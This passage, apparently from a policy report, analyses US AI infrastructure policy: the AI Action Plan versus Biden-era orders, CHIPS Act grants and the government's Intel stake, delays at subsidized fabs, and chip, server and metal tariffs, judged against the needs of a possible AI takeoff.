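Many of the plan's ideas about construction were already in two documents that Biden signed in his last months in office, although Trump's advisers presented the plan as a break with the previous administration. Biden (2024) wrote in *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* that keeping the lead in AI required the most advanced chips and computing facilities, and he told White House staff to coordinate faster permits for data centers, power plants and transmission lines. He also asked for an economic assessment of the country's position, which could cover chip manufacturing, skilled workers and electricity, but the 180-day deadline fell three months after he left office.

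Biden's economic adviser made the industrial argument more openly in *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard on National Security Memorandum* (Brainard, 2024). She recalled that critical technologies developed in the United States had moved abroad for lack of public support, and said AI leadership would need strong domestic foundations in chips, infrastructure and clean energy.

Biden's order of January 14, 2025, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), required the Defense and Energy departments each to look for at least three federal sites for data centers by the end of February and to choose companies to build on them by the end of June. Construction was to start by January 2026, and the data centers were to reach full capacity by the end of 2027.

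The Action Plan kept much of this approach. Both administrations offered federal land, looked for new categorical exclusions, used FAST-41 and considered nationwide water permits. Both also favored geothermal and nuclear power. Just Security's *Assessing the Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan* found notable continuity in efforts to reform permitting and meet AI's energy demand.

The conditions attached to building changed much more:

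- **Power.** Biden's order required companies on federal sites to obtain enough new clean power to match their data centers' use hour by hour. The Action Plan has no such condition and gives priority to power that can run on demand.
- **Labor.** Under Biden, officials choosing among companies had to consider whether they would pay prevailing wages, hire apprentices and sign agreements with unions. The plan promotes apprenticeships but sets no labor conditions for builders.
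- **Chips.** Biden's order told AI developers on federal sites to buy an "appropriate share" of their most advanced chips from US factories where practicable, or to prepare to use such chips. The Trump administration also wanted AI computing to rely on American products, but the plan includes no purchasing requirement.
- **Grid equipment.** The Energy Department was to forecast the supply of transformers every year and consider buying some itself, so that manufacturers could expand with less fear of being left without customers. It would have resold them later. The plan drops this idea.

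Trump revoked Biden's order on the day the plan came out. The effect on how fast data centers get built is hard to judge. Dropping the requirement to find new clean power for every hour of the day probably helped, since meeting it could easily have delayed a data center. But the transformer purchases addressed a physical shortage directly, and nothing in the plan replaced them. The permitting order does make transformer and turbine factories eligible for faster permits and financial help, which is useful only if companies decide to build the factories.

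### What the plan leaves out

The plan doesn't set aside any new money for construction or manufacturing. Trump's permitting order directed the Commerce Department to start an initiative that could offer loans, grants and tax incentives to large projects, but only within the funds Congress provides. Leslie Abrahams, an energy analyst at CSIS, criticized the order for steering existing public finance toward technology companies that could pay for their own power. She would rather have spent the money on projects that relieved congestion across the grid.

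The AI Action Plan mentions tariffs only as a way to press other countries into following US export controls. But by mid-2025, tariffs were affecting companies that import equipment for data centers and factories. Navin Girishankar, who heads the economic security department at CSIS, warned that frequent tariff changes made access to chips and other components less stable.

The plan doesn't mention immigration. Biden's memorandum had made it a national security priority to bring in people highly skilled in AI and related fields, and named chip production as one area that needed them. Just Security called the omission critical, since about half of the PhD-level AI researchers in the United States were born abroad. Girishankar expected the construction of data centers, fabs and energy projects to need more workers than the country could supply in the near term, however good the new training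 programs were.

The plan has no output targets, such as how many chips, gigawatts, transformers or robots the country should be able to produce, and none of its 23 recommendations on infrastructure and manufacturing has a deadline. An agency could therefore carry out its part in full without adding any physical capacity. The lack of targets and dates also makes it hard to judge whether the plan would be adequate in an AI takeoff.

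### How people received it

Frazier (2025), in *What Comes Next in AI Regulation?*, called the plan's reception surprisingly positive but thought the plan's broad scope could make it difficult to carry out. The Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives of large companies, backed the proposals on infrastructure and permits, according to a collection of endorsements at the American Presidency Project. Researchers at IAPS, an institute that studies the security risks of advanced AI, called the plan "a very promising start". A director at the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute was less enthusiastic, describing it as a mixed bag in comments the institute published.

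CSIS's analysts disagreed about the emphasis on speed. James Lewis thought clearing regulatory obstacles was essential because local opposition was increasingly blocking data centers. Abrahams agreed that electricity was a key bottleneck and that permits had to be faster, but objected to building for AI first. She noted that new factories and electrification could as much as double US electricity demand by 2050, and that utilities might spread the cost of serving data centers across all their customers. That could also slow construction, because local opposition is likely to grow if people think data centers are raising their bills.

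### How much the government has carried out

White House officials expected to put the plan's policies into effect within six to twelve months, according to Akin. The Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, checked the public record after thirteen months. Its count covers all three parts of the plan as of August 27, 2026:

| Status | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Completed | 7 |
| Partly implemented | 54 |
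| In progress | 9 |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 |
| Total | 103 |

Counts of the plan's recommendations vary. GovCIO's *One Year Later*, a review in a trade publication, gives more than 90. It describes the programs that agencies have started but does not say how many recommendations they have completed. The Wilson Center wants Congress to require a regular public report on all 103.

In this count, "completed" means only that an agency produced the document, program or other administrative result that the plan recommended. Some of the 33 unverifiable recommendations may be further along than they look, because agencies do part of their security work in secret.

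Agencies had made the most visible infrastructure progress on permits and federal sites. Two data center projects had entered the FAST-41 permitting program, and the Energy Department had selected four of its sites for a first round of development. Not all of this progress was due to the plan, since the department had identified 16 possible sites in April 2025, before the plan existed. For the grid, the government had offered about $1.9 billion for transmission upgrades and begun to change the rules for connecting large customers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology had drafted security guidance for AI data centers and invited research proposals on using AI to design and make chips.

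The Wilson Center could not yet attribute any data center or measurable amount of electricity to the plan. It also found no evidence that permits or grid connections were taking less time. At Savannah River in South Carolina, the government had chosen a company to negotiate a lease for a data center with its own power supply, but the project still needed a final lease, permits and safety reviews. Under Biden's timetable, companies would have been building on federal land by then, although that timetable might well have slipped too.

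The Wilson Center blames the slow results on how hard it has become to build anything large in the United States, not on the administration. That defense is fair, since few large projects could go from a policy document to operation in thirteen months. The slow pace also means that if an AI takeoff had begun in August 2026 and lasted less than two years, the plan would have contributed very little physical capacity at the start.

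## Chip subsidies and government shareholdings

Most federal money for chip factories comes from the CHIPS Act, which Biden signed in August 2022, three years before the Action Plan. The act provided $39 billion to help companies build or expand factories in the United States. The country's share of world chipmaking capacity had fallen from around 37 percent in 1990 to about 10 percent in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). The Trump administration has kept paying out the money, but since August 2025 it has asked some companies for shares in return.

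### How the money reaches a factory

A company that wants a grant goes through five steps:

1. **Application.** The Commerce Department opened the main competition in February 2023 and closed it in June 2024. Applicants had to show that state and local governments supported the project too.
2. **Preliminary terms.** The department signs a nonbinding memorandum with applicants it considers reasonably likely to succeed.
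3. **Final award.** Officials examine the proposal in detail, then negotiate a contract that sets the maximum grant.
4. **Milestones.** The contract lists stages that each project must reach. The company pays for the work itself.
5. **Payment.** When the company reaches a milestone, the department reimburses part of what it has spent.

This protects taxpayers from paying for a fab that is never built, but it is slow. *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act* (Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen, 2025) reports 692 initial statements of interest and 92 full applications. The department signed its first final award in September 2024, more than two years after the law passed. By the end of January 2025 it had awarded 19 companies up to $30.7 billion in grants and $5.5 billion in loans for 40 projects. About 59 percent of the grant money was for the most advanced processors and about 20 percent for the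 most advanced memory. In June 2026, another 12 companies had preliminary terms but no final award, and all had been waiting for more than a year.

In January 2024 TSMC postponed its second Arizona fab by at least a year and gave uncertainty about its subsidy as one reason. Trade publications reported that Samsung, the South Korean chipmaker, had delayed its Texas fab partly for the same reason. Waiting for subsidy decisions may therefore have slowed some of the construction that the program was meant to speed up.

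The investment tax credit is simpler than a grant because no official has to choose the project. A company that builds a fab, or a plant that makes chipmaking equipment, can subtract a share of the cost from its taxes whether or not it has a grant. In July 2025 Trump signed an increase in that share from 25 to 35 percent, which took effect at the end of the year.

For most large projects, the tax credit is worth more than the grant. Samsung planned to invest $37 billion in Texas and won a grant of about $4.7 billion, or 12.8 percent of the investment. If it all qualified for the credit, Samsung would get $9.25 billion at the old rate and $12.95 billion at the new one. The actual figure will be lower, since not every expense qualifies and some of the spending came before the increase.

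As of July 2026, the credit was open only to projects starting construction before December 31, 2026, and the CHIPS Act provides no new grant money after the 2026 fiscal year. Unless Congress extends them, companies that plan new fabs in response to an AI takeoff in 2027 would get neither the credit nor new grant money.

### The Intel deal

Trump wanted to abolish the CHIPS Act. He told Congress in March 2025 that companies took the money without spending it, and that tariffs would do more to bring fabs to the United States. His commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, instead set out to renegotiate the awards, and told senators that a grant of 4 percent or less of a project's cost seemed more appropriate. TSMC and the US memory maker Micron got below that level by announcing larger investments. Neither gave up any of its grant, and Micron's rose by $275 million. The lower ratios therefore depend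 on spending that the companies have promised but not yet completed.

With Intel, the government asked for shares. Under the agreement of August 22, 2025, it would invest $8.9 billion in return for 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, a stake of 9.9 percent, as Intel announced that day. None of this was new money. It consisted of:

- $5.7 billion in CHIPS Act grants that the government had awarded to Intel in November 2024 but not yet paid
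- $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a program that pays Intel to make advanced chips for the Defense Department

Intel had already received another $2.2 billion in grants, for which it gave no shares.

The terms appear in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors filed on August 25. The government has no seat on the board and must vote as the board recommends, with some exceptions to protect its own interests. It could not sell any shares for a year. It also received warrants, which give it the right to buy about 5 percent more of Intel at $20 a share if, within five years, the company gives up majority ownership of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies. Intel's finance chief said the arrangement was meant to discourage a sale of the factories.

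The deal also removed most of the conditions on the grants. A second filing, Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of August 29, includes the amended contract. Intel certified that it had already spent at least $7.865 billion on the projects, the full amount of its award, and the department paid the remaining $5.695 billion in one transfer on August 27. In return for its shares, the government gave up the milestone schedule, most reporting requirements and its right to part of any unexpectedly high profits. Intel still cannot use the money for dividends or share buybacks, and limits on its expansion in certain foreign countries remain.

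Intel is building two fabs outside Columbus, Ohio. The award assigned $1.5 billion to that project, but Intel can now move the money to its other US sites, as long as no project ends up with more than $3 billion. Under the original contract, the government could have withheld payment if construction fell behind. Now that it has paid, its main leverage over the project is whatever influence it has as a large shareholder.

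### Stakes in smaller companies

The Commerce Department has since applied the idea to companies at a much earlier stage. On July 29, 2026, it signed letters of intent to give seven companies up to $874 million for chip research, in exchange for a minority stake in each. The Department of Commerce listed these amounts:

| Company | Up to | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries | $300 million | Optical connections built in next to AI processors |
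| Kepler | $245 million | A new type of AI memory |
| Multibeam | $140 million | Advanced packaging |
| Extropic | $75 million | Chips that compute with natural heat fluctuations |
| Thintronics | $50 million | Insulating materials for chip connections |
| OBSIDIA Semiconductors | $34 million | Detection of counterfeit or tampered components |
| Aeluma | $30 million | Materials for lasers and light sensors |

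None of these awards is final, and none pays for a high-volume factory. The department expects its largest grant to bring forward US research on optical connections by two to three years. That could help in a long AI takeoff, but it would not increase chip supply at the start of a short one.

In May 2026 the department had announced a larger group of letters, worth $2.013 billion, with nine quantum-computing companies (Department of Commerce, 2026). It also asked for minority stakes in those companies. In September it completed an award of up to $375 million to GlobalFoundries for research toward a quantum-chip foundry. The government has also offered CHIPS Act money to USA Rare Earth, a mining and magnet company, in return for shares. But GlobalFoundries said in August 2025 that its earlier factory grant involved no shares, so the government seems to decide case by case whether to take them.

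### Arguments for and against taking shares

Lutnick argued that taxpayers should profit when public money makes a company more valuable. "We think America should get the benefit of the bargain," he said, as Fortune (2025) reported. By April 24, 2026, the government's Intel stake was worth about $36 billion, a paper gain of almost $27 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Government Stake in Intel Has Jumped 300% to $36 Billion* (2026).

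The original grants were not clearly a giveaway. Companies that won more than $150 million had to share profits above an agreed threshold with the government. The Intel deal replaced the government's claim on those profits with shares, which turned out to be worth far more but could have lost value. In the 2008 financial crisis, the government put nearly $50 billion into General Motors for a stake of roughly 60 percent and lost about $10 billion when it sold. The Next Web's *US government’s Intel stake jumps 300% to $36B* calls the Intel gain accidental and notes that the government has not explained when or how it would sell.

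The government's shareholding may also help the factories. Intel was cutting a quarter of its workforce when it made the deal, so $5.7 billion in immediate cash was useful, and the government's financial interest gives it more reason to want Intel to survive. Some analysts welcomed a "national champion" in advanced chips. Private investors have since become more willing to fund Intel's plans. In August 2026 the company prepared to sell $15 billion of new stock, later raised to $20 billion, partly to fund the Ohio fab, according to Semafor's *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel's stock sale* (2026). The government did not take part. This money could do more for construction than the original deal did, but it is unclear how much the government's shareholding contributed to Intel's recovery.

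Critics worry about favoritism because Lutnick's department awards grants to Intel's competitors and now profits when Intel's shares rise. Lutnick said the government had no intention of meddling in the business, but Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, called him before announcing the stock sale. The call suggests that companies find it hard to ignore a shareholder with this much power over them, even a passive one, though it does not prove that Lutnick interfered.

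Intel warned investors that the government's stake could expose it to new restrictions outside the United States, where it made 76 percent of its 2024 revenue. It also warned that other public bodies might ask for shares instead of giving grants, which would make new factories more expensive for Intel. Unlike receiving a grant, selling shares to raise the same amount leaves existing owners with a smaller part of the company. Other chipmakers may find US subsidies less attractive if they expect such demands.

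The deal's legality is also in dispute. Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, is suing the company's board and the Commerce Department, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026). *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) reports that documents from the case suggest the department pressed Intel to give up the stake in exchange for money the company had already won. The judge has scheduled a hearing for December 10, 2026. Intel had warned in its August 2025 filing that a court, Congress or a later administration might declare the deal void.

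### What the subsidized fabs have delivered

Intel expected its first Ohio fab to deliver chips in 2025. In February 2025 it postponed the opening to 2030 or 2031, saying it wanted new fabs to match its own needs and market demand. That July it said it might cancel the project if it couldn't find more customers.

Intel has continued building in Ohio and had spent $5 billion there by May 2026, including $1.4 billion in 2025, according to Axios' *As stock soars, good vibes are back for Intel in Ohio* (2026). It plans to invest $28 billion there in total. In October workers installed a major steel truss to support a roof or floor, and Intel still aimed to finish the first building in 2030 and begin operating it in 2030 or 2031, according to EconoTimes' *Steelwork Advances at Intel’s Ohio Site as Fab Operations Target 2030–31* (2026). So the government's investment has not brought the opening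 forward so far.

Intel has made more progress in Arizona. Its Fab 52 was making chips on 18A, the company's most advanced production process at the time, by October 2025. The chips include a laptop processor and a server processor, but neither is an AI accelerator. At the neighboring Fab 62, Intel began installing production tools in October 2026 and expects mass production by late 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel installs production tools at Fab 62 in Arizona*.

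TSMC, which won the largest package of grants and loans at $11.6 billion, has opened its first Arizona fab. A second will follow in 2027 or 2028 and a third later in the decade, according to *Intel Ohio One*, an article on an investment website. The Congressional Research Service cites reports from December 2025 that TSMC had settled on 2027 for the second.

| Plant | First planned start | Revised start | Reasons reported for the change |
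|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, Ohio, first fab | 2025 | 2030 or 2031 | Too few customers |
| TSMC, Arizona, first fab | 2024 | 2025 | Too few skilled installers |
| TSMC, Arizona, second fab | 2026 | 2028, then 2027 | Uncertain subsidy, then strong AI demand |
| Samsung, Texas | 2024 | 2025 | Wait for the subsidy |
| Micron, New York, first fab | 2028 | Third quarter of 2030 | Shortages of labor and supplies |
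| Amkor, Arizona, packaging plant | 2027 | 2028 | Larger project on a new site |

Samsung announced its revised date in December 2023, and the Congressional Research Service does not report whether the fab met it. Micron started construction in New York in January 2026. In December 2024, SK Hynix, a South Korean memory maker, won up to $958 million in grants and loans for a plant in West Lafayette, Indiana. The review gives no opening date for the plant.

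The CHIPS Act can't fairly be blamed for all these delays, since several companies announced their first dates before they knew whether they would get a subsidy. Not every new fab can be credited to the act either. Intel started building Fab 52 in late 2021, before the act became law, although the company may have expected such a law. To measure the act's effect, researchers would need to know what companies would have built without it.

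### Effects on jobs

Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen tried to answer that question for employment, where data become available sooner than for chip production. They used difference-in-differences, which compares how two groups change over time. In a hypothetical example, if counties with chip plants gained an average of 150 jobs and similar counties without them gained 40, the researchers would attribute the difference of 110 jobs to the policy. The method assumes that average job gains in both groups would have been the same without the policy.

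They made two comparisons, using quarterly employment records:

- **Chip counties and other high-tech counties.** The 149 counties that already had semiconductor facilities gained about 110 more chip jobs each than counties with other high-tech industries, an increase of 12.7 percent.
- **Counties with fabs and other chip counties.** The 83 counties that already had a fab gained about 180 more chip jobs each than counties with only other kinds of semiconductor facilities, an increase of 11.8 percent.

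The second comparison is useful because most of the money was meant for fabs. If the whole chip industry had grown for some unrelated reason, both groups would have benefited.

Multiplying the per-county estimate by the number of counties gives roughly 15,000 to 16,000 additional chip jobs nationwide. In the 2026 version, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Erten and colleagues estimate another 15,000 to 30,000 indirect jobs in related sectors, down from 28,000 to 35,000 in the December 2025 version. The evidence is strongest for construction and mixed for suppliers and for total employment in the counties.

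Hiring began to rise in June 2021, when the Senate passed an earlier version of the bill. Companies evidently hired in anticipation of the subsidies, which suggests that a credible promise of support can speed up investment before any money arrives.

The national totals are less certain than the county figures because the method can't detect effects that all counties share. The calculation could miss or misstate the result if the law raised engineers' wages everywhere or drew workers away from the comparison counties. Erten and colleagues think these effects were small. They also call the job gains modest compared with the $52.7 billion that Congress provided under the act, but point out that chipmaking relies far more on expensive machinery than on labor. The money comes to between $1.2 million and $1.8 million for each of the 30,000 to 45,000 total jobs. That would be a poor result for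 a jobs program, but many supporters cared more about secure chip supplies, which the study doesn't measure.

### Following an AI accelerator through the supply chain

Producing chips in the United States does not by itself give the country a domestic supply of AI accelerators, which would require completing every step of making them there.

TSMC's first Arizona fab could make the processor wafers if the company designed the processor for TSMC's N4 process. A design for the newer 3-nanometer process would have to wait for the second fab in 2027 or go to a fab abroad. Intel's Fab 52 could also make them, but a design made for one manufacturer's process generally needs considerable rework before another can produce it.

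High-bandwidth memory would probably have to come from abroad. The Congressional Research Service doesn't identify any US plant that makes it, and Micron's first New York fab won't open until 2030. Micron's original grant of nearly $6.2 billion was about 20 percent of the program's grant money and nearly all of what it gave for the most advanced memory.

Amkor, which specializes in packaging chips for other companies, does not expect its Arizona plant to start production until 2028. Intel has been investing in advanced packaging in the United States and could offer an alternative, but designers of AI accelerators would have to adapt their products to Intel's methods. Without packaging in the United States, processors made there would have to be sent abroad and return as part of an accelerator.

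In server assembly, workers mount accelerators on circuit boards and install the boards in servers with power supplies and cooling. This step doesn't need a fab, so a company could do it in the United States with imported parts. CHIPS Act grants pay for making and packaging chips but not for assembling servers. Tariffs have become the main tool for influencing where companies build servers.

The Congressional Research Service gives no output figures for any of these plants. But memory and packaging would limit production, and given the dates for both, probably very few accelerators, and possibly none, were made entirely in the United States in late 2026.

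The grants did little to correct this imbalance. Amkor's $407 million was 1.3 percent of the total, compared with 59 percent for advanced processors. Fabs cost much more than packaging plants, so equal amounts would make no sense. But if a conflict cut off packaging in Asia before 2028, making more processors in Arizona would add few usable accelerators. In an AI takeoff without such a conflict, the US fabs would still help, because foreign plants could package their output if they had spare capacity.

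### How long a fab takes in the United States and Taiwan

A US fab takes about twice as long to build as one in Taiwan and costs about twice as much, according to a February 2025 article in the trade publication Semiconductor Digest that the Congressional Research Service cites. The comparison is rough because companies measure construction time from different starting points and fabs differ.

Chamber Business News' *Intel unveils Panther Lake architecture, showcases Arizona’s Fab 52* (2025) reports that construction of Intel's Fab 52 started in late 2021. The fab began producing chips in 2025, about four years later. Micron's schedule in New York allows about four and a half years. If the two-to-one ratio between US and Taiwanese timelines held for the whole process, similar fabs in Taiwan would take a little over two years.

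One cause of the difference is experience. A fab needs people who can install extremely sensitive machines in very clean rooms, and the United States had built few advanced fabs in recent decades. When TSMC couldn't find enough of these workers in Arizona in 2023, it proposed bringing some from Taiwan. Local construction unions objected, and the dispute lasted until that December, when TSMC agreed to support a training program and the unions accepted that some specialists would come from abroad. Each new fab should make the next one easier to build, but only if companies build steadily enough to keep experienced crews together.

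Permits are another cause. A 2024 law exempted many subsidized fabs from federal environmental review, but Micron still needed a review because it planned to fill more than 200 acres of wetlands.

Faster construction alone would not remove the delay, because chipmakers must still install and adjust the machines, then run test wafers until enough of the chips work. TSMC finished the building for its second Arizona fab ahead of schedule in April 2025 but doesn't expect mass production until 2027. Intel is allowing about two years at Fab 62 between installing the first tools and mass production. Even a fab whose building was already finished could therefore start mass production too late for an AI takeoff that lasted less than two years.

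Demand can speed up fab construction somewhat. TSMC brought its second fab forward by a year because customers wanted more AI chips, and Intel said in February 2025 that it could speed up work in Ohio if customers appeared, according to Fortune. An AI takeoff would presumably create such customers, so a subsidy for a partly built fab could be worth more than the fab's current output suggests.

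## Tariffs on chips, servers and parts

Tariffs are meant to build up US industry by making imported chips more expensive, unlike subsidies, which lower the cost of producing chips in the United States. Because most of the computing equipment in American data centers is imported, tariffs could also slow the construction of AI infrastructure. In January 2026 the administration avoided this conflict by taxing only a few advanced chips and exempting almost everyone who uses them in the United States.

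### How a Section 232 tariff comes about

Before a president can impose a Section 232 tariff, the Commerce Department must investigate whether imports of the product threaten national security. The president then decides whether he agrees with the findings and whether to respond with tariffs, negotiations or both. The government doesn't have to show that foreign sellers broke trade rules or harmed an American industry, according to *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, a client note from the law firm White & Case. That makes Section 232 easier to use than most trade laws.

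The Commerce Department sent Trump its report on chips on December 22, 2025, but did not release it at the time. Its main findings appear in *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), the proclamation with which Trump imposed the tariff on January 14. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick found that the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips but fully manufactures only about 10 percent of those it needs. An interruption of imports could therefore strain industry and the armed forces.

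Lutnick's finding on AI chips was narrower. He considered imports a threat only when they don't help build up the US technology supply chain. The tariff's exceptions are based on this qualification.

### The January 2026 tariff

The tariff took effect on January 15 at a rate of 25 percent. An importer owes it only if the product meets three conditions:

1. It belongs to one of three customs categories, which cover certain computer equipment and parts.
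2. It is, or contains, a processor within one of two narrow performance ranges.
3. The importer can't claim an exception based on how the product will be used.

The ranges cover two chips that the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* gives as examples. Total processing performance, a measure from US export controls, combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations.

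| Chip | Range of total processing performance | Range of memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 14,000 to 17,500 | 4,500 to 5,000 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,800 to 21,100 | 5,800 to 6,200 |

Because the ranges have upper limits, more powerful chips don't owe the tariff at all. Even an H200 is exempt if the importer intends it for one of these uses:

- data centers in the United States
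- repairs and replacements
- research and development
- startups
- consumer products, including personal computers and cars
- civilian industry, including factory robots
- government agencies and other public bodies

Lutnick can add other uses that he thinks would strengthen the domestic supply chain.

These exceptions leave few buyers paying the tariff. White & Case concluded that it was aimed at chips bound for China. Under export rules issued at the same time, a company must have an independent laboratory in the United States test H200s before selling them in China. The chips are made abroad, so they have to be imported for the test, and the seller pays the 25 percent tariff before sending them on. The proclamation rules out the duty refund that importers can often get on goods they re-export. Trump had already said that he wanted a 25 percent cut of these sales.

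The tariff therefore works mainly as a charge on exports to China, and it gives companies little reason to make chips in the United States. In the first half of 2026, companies imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units and paid almost none of this tariff, according to *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026). A 25 percent tariff on all of them would have cost about $36 billion. Hsiao attributes this to the data center exemption, although the most powerful accelerators fall outside the tariff's performance ranges and would have been spared anyway.

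### The planned second phase

Lutnick also recommended a second phase, in which Trump would impose broader chip tariffs at a "significant" rate after trade negotiations ended. Companies that invest in US production would get relief through a tariff offset. The proclamation doesn't specify the rate, but Trump had proposed 100 percent in August 2025. That could have raised the cost of AI servers by as much as 75 percent, according to CSIS's *How Tariffs Could Derail the United States’ $3 Trillion AI Buildout*.

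The proclamation required Lutnick to update Trump by July 1, 2026 on the market for data center chips, so that Trump could decide whether to change the tariff. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) reports that nobody had published the update by August 27. Lutnick may still have delivered it on time, since he only had to report to the president. Either way, companies were planning data centers without knowing whether the exemption would last.

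In late August Politico reported that officials were considering tariffs on goods that contain chips, including laptops, game consoles and data center servers. Another option would set separate rates and quotas for each country. On September 2 Lutnick confirmed that he wanted to tie tariff relief to investment in US chip manufacturing. The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026) quotes him as saying, "If you build here, you don't pay." He compared the policy to the administration's treatment of drug companies, which had received relief for making innovative medicines in the United States.

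The definition of building matters because a cloud company may spend tens of billions of dollars on American data centers without owning a fab. The think tank ITIF opposes the tariffs, but its *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* (2026) recommends that, if they go ahead, the offset cover chip designers and companies that invest in AI infrastructure. That would protect AI construction but also give relief to companies that add no chipmaking capacity.

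By early December 2026 Trump had not announced the second phase, and the January tariff remained in force with its exceptions. The exemption for data centers was still under review in October, according to *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) by the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group. CCIA added that the exemption covers only sites above 100 megawatts, which leaves out many smaller data centers.

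### The Taiwan agreement

Taiwan and the United States signed an investment memorandum in January 2026, Taiwan News reported. Under the terms the Commerce Department announced that month, Taiwanese companies would invest at least $250 billion in US chip and technology production. In return, a company building a US fab could import chips free of Section 232 tariffs, up to 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity. The limit would fall to 1.5 times once the fab was finished.

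For example, a company building a fab that can process 20,000 wafers a month could import the equivalent of 50,000 wafers a month during construction and 30,000 afterwards. This is a stronger incentive than an exemption for anyone who invests, because each addition to US capacity earns more tariff relief. But the limit drops when the fab opens, which slightly weakens the incentive to finish quickly.

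The promised relief has little value until the United States imposes a broad chip tariff. It is also unclear how an allowance for chips would apply to servers. About 80 percent of the chips the United States imports arrive inside other goods, according to CSIS's *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout*, and the company that imports a server is often not the one that made its chips.

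### Tariffs over excess capacity

Taiwanese goods also face tariffs under Section 301, the 1974 provision that lets the government respond to foreign practices it considers unfair. Since July 24, 2026, some have been subject to a 10 percent tariff under an action on forced labor that covers 60 economies, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. announces Section 301 tariffs; some Taiwan goods to face 10% duty* (2026).

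A second group of cases concerns "structural excess capacity", the charge that foreign governments' policies lead factories to make more than the market would support. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) started these cases in March with USTR's *Initiation of Section 301 Investigations* (2026) and held four days of hearings in May, according to the case records in USTR's *Section 301* (2026). On November 25, USTR (2026) determined that practices in 14 economies were unreasonable and burdened or restricted US commerce. It proposed these maximum rates, as listed in Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026):

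| Economy | Proposed maximum | Maximum after a trade agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 35% | 20% |
| India | 25% | 17% |
| Singapore | 20% | 10% |
| China | 20% | Not applicable |
| Bangladesh, Cambodia, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand | 18% | Not applicable |
| EU, Japan, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan | 15% | Already reflects existing deals |

China's rate could rise to 40 percent if its trade truce with the United States collapses, according to The Korea Times' *US proposes tariffs over excess production* (2026). None of these tariffs is in effect. USTR is accepting comments until January 5, 2027, and hearings begin on January 25.

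The most important part of USTR's Taiwan proposal for AI is its list of exempt goods. According to a Taiwanese news report, *301草案細節曝光 AI伺服器擬豁免* (羅, 2026), complete servers, processing units, storage, circuit boards, network switches and chips would be exempt whatever their use. Computer power supplies, lithium batteries, fans and heat exchangers would be exempt only if they are for civil aircraft. Taiwan's tariff rate would be 15 percent under the main proposal and up to 25 percent under an alternative.

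The proposal could discourage companies from assembling servers in the United States. Suppose a rack of AI servers costs $3 million, including $200,000 of power and cooling parts from Taiwan (both figures are invented). If a Taiwanese factory assembles the rack, the importer owes no tariff. If an American factory assembles it from imported parts, the factory pays 15 percent on the $200,000, or $30,000. That is only 1 percent of the rack's price, but it could matter to assemblers with thin profit margins. They could avoid the tariff by buying the parts from American suppliers, if those suppliers can make enough.

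Mexico was part of the original investigation, but USTR has not yet made a finding on it. Mexico exported about $80 billion of servers in 2025, nearly as much as Taiwan's $86 billion. Until USTR decides, companies can't tell whether moving assembly from Taiwan to Mexico would lower their tariffs or raise them.

USTR said several trade and industry groups support the proposal, according to EconoTimes' *US trade groups back proposed tariffs on excess production* (2026). *USTR’s Overcapacity Findings* (Gundermann, CSIS, 2026) argues that the tariffs would hurt American efforts to reduce global excess capacity. Another objection is that the government has stretched the definition of excess capacity. *What the Heck Is “Structural Excess Capacity”?*, a post on the economics blog Econbrowser, traces the 80 percent benchmark in USTR's approach to research on steel. It also notes that a year earlier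 USTR had discussed overcapacity in only two economies, China and Indonesia. The charge of excess capacity fits AI hardware especially badly because buyers face shortages of it, which may be one reason the Taiwan list exempts chips and servers.

### Steel, aluminum and copper

Builders already pay tariffs on metals. Trump raised the rates on steel and aluminum to 50 percent in 2025 and added a 50 percent tariff on many copper products that August, though refined copper is exempt for now. The United States imports about 26 percent of the steel it uses and half of its aluminum, according to CSIS, so builders can't easily avoid the cost. They may pay more even for American steel, because domestic mills can raise prices when imports become more expensive.

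The tariffs also cover some finished goods that contain metal. In April 2026 the administration changed the list of covered goods and explicitly excluded accelerator cards and server racks. Large backup generators, switchgear and several other kinds of power equipment aren't on the list either. The tariffs mainly raise the cost of structural steel and cooling equipment, with smaller effects on pump parts, insulated wire and transformer components. Even in cooling systems made in the United States, 30 to 60 percent of the content is typically imported, including compressors subject to the tariffs.

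If a $10 billion data center needed $200 million of imported steel products, a 50 percent tariff on them would add $100 million, or 1 percent, to the project's cost. A tariff on servers would add far more. The metal tariffs may do more damage to the factories that reindustrialization is supposed to produce, because a plant that makes transformers or machine tools needs metal for its products as well as its building.

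### What a tariff on chips and servers would cost

The best-known estimate comes from CCIA, whose members have included Amazon, Google and Meta. These companies are among the largest buyers of AI servers, so they have an obvious interest in keeping the exemption. CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026) assumes that the second phase would put a 25 percent tariff on both chips and servers, and multiplies three numbers:

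78% of spending on computing equipment × 80% imported × 25% tariff = 15.6%

A $10 billion data center would contain $7.8 billion of computing equipment, $6.24 billion of it imported. The tariff on those imports would be $1.56 billion.

The arithmetic is simple enough to test by changing one assumption at a time.

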